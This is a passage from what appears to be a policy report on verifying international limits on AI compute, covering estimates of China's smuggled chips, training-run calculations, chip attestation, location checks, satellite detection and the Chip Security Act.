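A pledge on chip stocks would cap the total a country holds, whoever owns the chips and whether or not they are switched on. Checking it means counting every chip, including those in a university basement or a dealer's storeroom, so all the uncertainty about smuggling applies. Suppose China promised to hold no more than two million H100e. Epoch AI counts about 1.2 million that China bought legally or made itself. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips gives a total of 1.5 to 2.8 million, so outsiders could not tell whether China was under the cap when it signed.

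A pledge on data centres would limit the size or speed of large sites. Checkers would have to find buildings and estimate what was inside, but they could ignore small lots of chips. Two of the eight proposals set ceilings on processing speed, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the ceilings equal about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

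A pledge on training runs would cap the number of operations used to build one model, so a data centre full of chips that only answer chatbot users would not break it. But checkers would need to know what chips had been doing for months, including chips in other countries, which even a perfect count of the chips inside China would miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot import the chips. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, points out that Chinese firms operating in the United States can freely buy advanced chips there.

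*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides the task into checks on declared and undeclared compute. For declared compute, checkers confirm that each model was trained as its developer claims and has the properties the rules require. For undeclared compute, they confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody is hiding other data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Smuggled chips matter most to the search for hidden compute. Strong checks at known sites can't make up for a poor search, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check.

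### From a chip total to a training run

To estimate what the smuggled chips could do, we assume each H100e performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so we assume they reach 35 percent of that speed. A 90-day run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so one chip would perform 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million, or about 2.7 × 10²¹ operations.

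Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a leading model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table applies the same formula to Epoch AI's three figures for smuggled compute.

| Smuggled compute, H100e | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (low end) | about 0.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 |
| 660,000 (median) | about 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 |
| 1.6 million (high end) | about 4.4 × 10²⁷ | 8.7 |

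About 184,000 H100s would match Grok 4's training compute in 90 days. That is 28 percent of the median estimate and 63 percent of the low end, so on paper even the low end is enough.

The number of chips needed depends a lot on the assumptions. If the chips ran at 25 percent of full speed, the same run would need about 257,000 of them. A developer willing to wait 180 days would need only 92,000, so a limit on chips slows a determined developer but doesn't stop it unless training time is also limited.

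Four of the eight proposals set a hard limit on the operations in one training run, and the limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Limit on one run, operations | Proposals that use it | H100s needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 | about 370 |
| 10²⁵ | 1 | about 3,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 2 | about 370,000 |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, sets the strictest limit. The 1,776 chips that Hsu delivered in the Texas case would reach that limit in 19 days. Whether smugglers brought in 290,000 H100e or 1.6 million would hardly matter under this treaty, because either quantity could exceed the limit hundreds of times over.

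The size of the total matters more under a limit of 10²⁷. All 290,000 H100e at the low end would take 114 days to reach that limit, while 660,000 would take 50 days. Either way, someone would have to get hundreds of thousands of chips working on one model.

### Why scattered lots are worth less

The calculation treats all the smuggled chips as one machine. In the public cases, brokers sold chips in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand, and the best documented machines in Shanghai belonged to three companies. Chips must constantly exchange results during training, so a group spread over several cities would spend most of its time waiting unless its owner used special methods. Mixing A100s with B200s also wastes time, because the faster chips finish their share early and wait for the slower ones.

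Much of the hardware also arrived too late for a training run that started in early 2025. By Epoch AI's median estimates, smugglers brought in 480,000 of the 660,000 H100e during 2025. Some chips will have broken down, and others are being used to run models for users.

If one laboratory controlled a quarter of the median total, it would have 165,000 H100e and could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, slightly fewer than Grok 4 needed. If the largest smuggled cluster held a tenth of the total, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 250 days on it. Nobody knows the real shares. No public record documents a smuggled cluster above ChinaTalk's threshold of 2,000 chips, though two of the brokers' deals would have been big enough to fill one.

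Discounting scattered chips too heavily could be a mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that methods for training over slow connections are improving, which would let a developer spread a training run over smaller sites. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many places as one cluster if a single organisation controls them. The Chinese government could also order companies to pool their hardware, but pooling would take buildings and a lot of electricity, which are easier to detect than chips.

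Under a pledge on chip stocks, scattered chips count as much as chips held together, and small lots are the hardest to find.

### Declared baselines

Most proposals would begin with each country declaring how much computing power it has. Even a dishonest declaration can be useful, because it commits a government to numbers that others can test.

The smuggling estimates would be a poor check on those numbers. Suppose China declared 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting Epoch AI's 1.2 million for legal and domestic chips leaves 400,000 smuggled, which is well within the estimated range. If the median estimate is right, the declaration would have left out 260,000 H100e, which could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, enough to train another Grok 4. An omission of that size could not be distinguished from ordinary error in the estimate.

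A list of serial numbers would be much more useful. Sellers could compare it with their own records, as Gigabyte did when it matched the rack in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. If some of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips appeared on China's list, that would settle where those chips went. If none did, investigators could search warehouses in Southeast Asia or suspect that the list was incomplete.

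The comparison works only if sellers share their records. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to the Lowyat.NET report *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. CNAS went further in 2025, proposing that owners be required to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold. CNAS thought BIS could impose this requirement under its existing powers.

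Chinese companies would have good reason to leave smuggled chips off a declaration, since each serial number could lead American prosecutors to a supplier. The United States could promise not to use the declaration in court, but it would be giving up evidence in live cases. The Chinese government may not know about all the chips either, because a company that hid its purchases from the United States may not have told Chinese officials about them. A declaration could therefore be wrong without the government having lied.

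Chips made after an agreement would be easier to account for. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody, in which firms document each transfer and storage of components, along with inspections of factories and their inventories. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because very few companies can make the parts. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. China's foundry, SMIC, would also have to admit inspectors. These measures would not recover the chips that smugglers moved in 2024 and 2025.

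### Inspections that switch the machines on

Testing whether the chips worked would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case. Recent Nvidia chips have a suitable built-in test called attestation. The chip measures its own internal software and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. Nvidia compares the signed result with the values it expects and reports a pass or a fail. Moving a sticker from a real chip's box to a replica's would not make the replica pass, because the signature comes from the chip.

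Inspectors could detect fake servers without testing every machine. If a tenth of the servers in a warehouse were fake, a random sample of 30 would include at least one fake 96 percent of the time. If nearly all of them were fake, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, the first machine tested would probably be fake.

Nvidia supports attestation only on its Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, which leaves out the H100 and H200. By Epoch AI's median estimates, about 140,000 of the 466,000 smuggled chips are Blackwells, and they hold a little over half the smuggled compute. Attestation would not work on the rest. With older chips, inspectors could time a known calculation. This would show that a machine was real but not which machine it was, so an owner could move the same servers from one site to the next. Inspecting the sites on the same day would prevent that.

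How much notice the owner gets before an inspection matters as much as the test itself. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about a bill in Congress, Rehman (2026) objects to the bill's reference to "periodic" audits. She argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move things before the auditors arrive. She says she has no legal background, but the Super Micro case supports her argument, since the recording of men moving labels with a hair dryer dates from the day before the government's visit.

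All of this assumes that inspectors can get into the building. American officers can already visit buyers named on export papers, but a smuggled chip in China has no such papers. An agreement would have to give inspectors quick access to places that China had not declared.

At declared sites, the checks could go much further. The draft treaty provides for continuous on-site verification, with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun some declared work to see whether it gave the same result. A pledge on training runs needs checks like these because the chips are allowed to run and inspectors must find out what they compute. Baker and colleagues judge that the technical checks could be circumvented until engineers solve a list of open problems. They expect that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner.

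### Location checks

Nvidia software can also estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report relayed by TechInformed.

The method works because signals in optical fibre can travel only about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the request was sent comes from at most 1,000 kilometres away. If a server in Singapore gets such a reply, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres away.

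A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip might be in Shanghai or it might be in Johor on a congested network. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but it can't by itself show that a chip is in China. If the chip itself has to sign the reply, sending the signal through a relay in Singapore would not fool the check, since the relay can only add delay. The signing requirement again makes the check better suited to Blackwells than to older models.

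Nvidia's product for this is Fleet Intelligence, which it launched mainly as a tool for managing data centres. The owner installs a small program on each machine to report the chip's condition and identity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that the tool was voluntary, except for Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted official partner status, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The results would be available for Commerce Department audits.

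The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at that point. Megaspeed alone had imported 136,000.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, soon after the Super Micro indictment. As of December 4, 2026, it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's Bloomberg article *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

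Accounts of what the act requires differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which carries a release from the House committee on China, presents it as a mandate for location verification. But the committee's text defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include on-site audits, and Rehman reads the act as offering a choice of about four options. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the act does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and that the Commerce Secretary can waive parts of it. According to Eastland, the version headed for the defence bill requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and the mechanism it chooses would determine how much the law adds to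 the count.

Some of the known cases would have looked different with location checks. The Blackwell rack that Gigabyte shipped to Malaysia in late 2025 would have stopped reporting, or started reporting from too far away, soon after it left. Instead, journalists found it in loan papers about a year later. The replicas in the Super Micro case could not have responded to a check. For Megaspeed, the checks would have separated the chips that were running from the rest, but a server that did not report could have been either smuggled or new and still in its box.

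Other cases would have gone undetected. Lui allegedly shipped A100s and H100s, which can't sign a reply. The Florida group seems to have bought its chips through ordinary American sales, so a rule for declared exports would not have covered them, and catching them would have required a check built into every chip at the factory.

Location checks would be hardest to apply to chips already in China. Their owners have no reason to install software that reports them to an American company, and a chip that never connects to the internet can't respond to a check. The checks would therefore mainly stop the uncertainty from growing.

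Location checks could still narrow the range of smuggling estimates indirectly. CNAS argued that requiring owners outside China to prove periodically where their chips were would show the scale of smuggling as well as help to stop it. If 95 percent of the chips sold to Malaysia responded to a check, at most 5 percent could have left the country, not counting any that moved after responding. That 5 percent would also include broken and stored machines. Owners of older chips would need some other way to prove location.

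### Objections to tracking chips

The American chip industry opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a later MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible, at least for newer chips with cooperative owners.

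Nvidia's security objection is more substantial. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. This objection applies less to location checks, which only ask a chip for a reply, than to kill switches, which let an outsider turn it off. Nvidia describes its own program as open source and unable to change the machine it runs on.

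Chinese officials have also objected, warning Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. Washington can ignore that complaint under an export control, since the buyer can always decline the chip, but not under a mutual pledge. An American company would own the keys and the servers that time the chips' replies, so Beijing would have to trust it to report honestly on Chinese data centres and not to pass their locations to the US military.

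Baker and colleagues suggest devices that both sides inspect and then attach to the chips from outside, so that neither has to trust the other's hardware. They also propose requiring several parties to approve any step that switches chips off. Engineers have yet to build and test many of these devices.

### Power and satellite evidence

Electricity and cooling are hard to hide at large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and that detection gets much harder below that. They rely on a test in which a computer program classified satellite images, finding every data centre above 10 megawatts and missing all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that a single analysis supports the threshold and that intelligence agencies may do better.

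The difference comes from the cooling equipment. The last column uses the same assumptions as the Grok 4 calculation.

| Size, H100e | Power | What is visible outside | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, odd for so small a building | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
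| 100 | about 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 2.7 × 10²³ |

A pledge with a limit of 10²⁷ operations would be fairly safe from small hidden sites, since a site with 10,000 H100s would need about nine years to reach it. The same site could reach a limit of 10²⁵ in about 33 days, so satellites could help least in checking the proposals that would restrict AI most.

Newer chips also reduce the size of the site that inspectors would have to find for a given amount of computing power. A B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for about 1.4 times the power, so a 10-megawatt site full of B200s could hold around 17,500 H100e.

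All 660,000 smuggled H100e would fill 66 sites of 10,000, most of which satellites should find, or 660 sites of 1,000, each of which would look like an ordinary commercial building. Satellite images also don't show whether a site's chips are Nvidia's or Huawei's. A picture of a busy data centre at Yiwu, the planned site for 80,500 chips, would show that it held a lot of hardware, but not that smugglers had supplied it.

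Power capacity can also show that chips are not where their owner says. American officials argued this about the Thai buyer in the Super Micro case, which didn't have the roughly 100 megawatts its servers needed. Megaspeed is a weaker example. Tom's Hardware reports that its Malaysian landlord freed 68.4 megawatts by ending Megaspeed's contract in April 2026. At about a kilowatt per H100, that would run 68,000 chips, half the number Megaspeed had imported. But Megaspeed had other sites, so the gap remains unexplained and doesn't prove that the other chips went to China.

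Utilities could provide much better data than satellites, but only if the government let them. Even with accurate power records, a computing site drawing 100 kilowatts would be hard to pick out, because that load is normal for a medium-sized business and there are millions of those.

An owner can hide a site better than these figures suggest by putting it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s can't be ruled out if someone is actively concealing them.

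Below that size, checkers would depend largely on informants. The Senate had passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, but the House had not, when *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported the vote. The bill would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that BIS collects and protect them from dismissal. That could encourage a warehouse worker in Thailand to report smuggling, but an engineer in Xinjiang who reported her employer to a foreign government would be taking a far greater risk, and she would receive nothing if BIS couldn't collect the fine from a Chinese company.

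### What smuggling shows about keeping an agreement

Chip smuggling is weaker evidence than it may seem that China would cheat on a treaty. The people American prosecutors have charged are traders, brokers and company executives accused of breaking American law. Because China never promised to obey the export controls, its government could refuse to enforce them and still keep a treaty it had signed. Dealers who sold the chips inside the country broke no Chinese law.

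A government that would keep a pledge on compute and one that would break it would both probably have let the smuggling go on. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be either kind. Suppose also that the first kind would tolerate smuggling 80 percent of the time and the second 95 percent. Learning that China tolerated the smuggling would then raise the observer's estimate of the chance of cheating only from 50 to 54 percent. These rates are invented, but the result would be similar for any pair of rates that are both high.

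The case for suspicion is stronger if the state itself was buying. Procurement records list public universities and units of the Chinese military among those seeking restricted chips. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that, according to the office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the informants bill, some chips reached military research institutions and companies linked to the armed forces. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, goes further and accuses China itself of trying to get round the controls. If the allegations about the military are right, parts of the Chinese state were willing to secretly buy chips that another country had forbidden them to have, though they weren't breaking a Chinese commitment.

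Smuggling cases show how a pledge on compute could be broken. The trade has created a network of brokers, shell companies and freight agents who know how to move thousands of servers and, allegedly, how to stage an inspection. The Chinese government could use them if it decided to cheat. They could also put China in breach of a chip limit against the government's wishes, if companies kept importing chips after Beijing had promised to stop.

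China seems able to control the trade when it wants to. It restricted imports of the H20 in 2025, and companies need its approval to buy even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. It therefore seems to be choosing to let the grey market survive. That makes its behaviour after a pledge much more informative than its behaviour before one. If Chinese customs officers began seizing undeclared servers, that would be evidence of good faith. If the dealers in Shenzhen carried on as before, China could no longer use the excuse that it had promised nothing.

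Almost all the evidence also comes from the American side. Prosecutors wrote the indictments, officials gave the anonymous briefings, and research groups produced the main estimates. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, and some of the firmest findings rest on Chinese loan papers and tenders. But a Chinese negotiator would not accept an American estimate of 660,000 as the starting point for an inspection, especially with so wide a range.

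### China's view of American compute

China's chips are also hard to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed about a quarter of the remainder, 1.12 million, to China. The other 3.36 million belong to small companies or to owners it could not identify. That is about five times the median estimate for smuggled chips, though the two counts may use slightly different units. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres gives locations for only 15 percent of the world's chips.

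Not all of the untraced chips are American. China has some advantages in checking a pledge, because American technology companies publish accounts, apply for building permits and announce their largest data centres. But cloud companies own much of the compute and rent it to many customers, and the four largest would not tell ChinaTalk what share of it Chinese firms used. Beijing would be even less likely to learn which laboratory was using a given building in Texas, or how many chips American intelligence agencies had.

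Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. An obvious step would be for each side to ask the other for a list of chip serial numbers, but the American records are incomplete too. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 cover only exports, so they don't include a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia.
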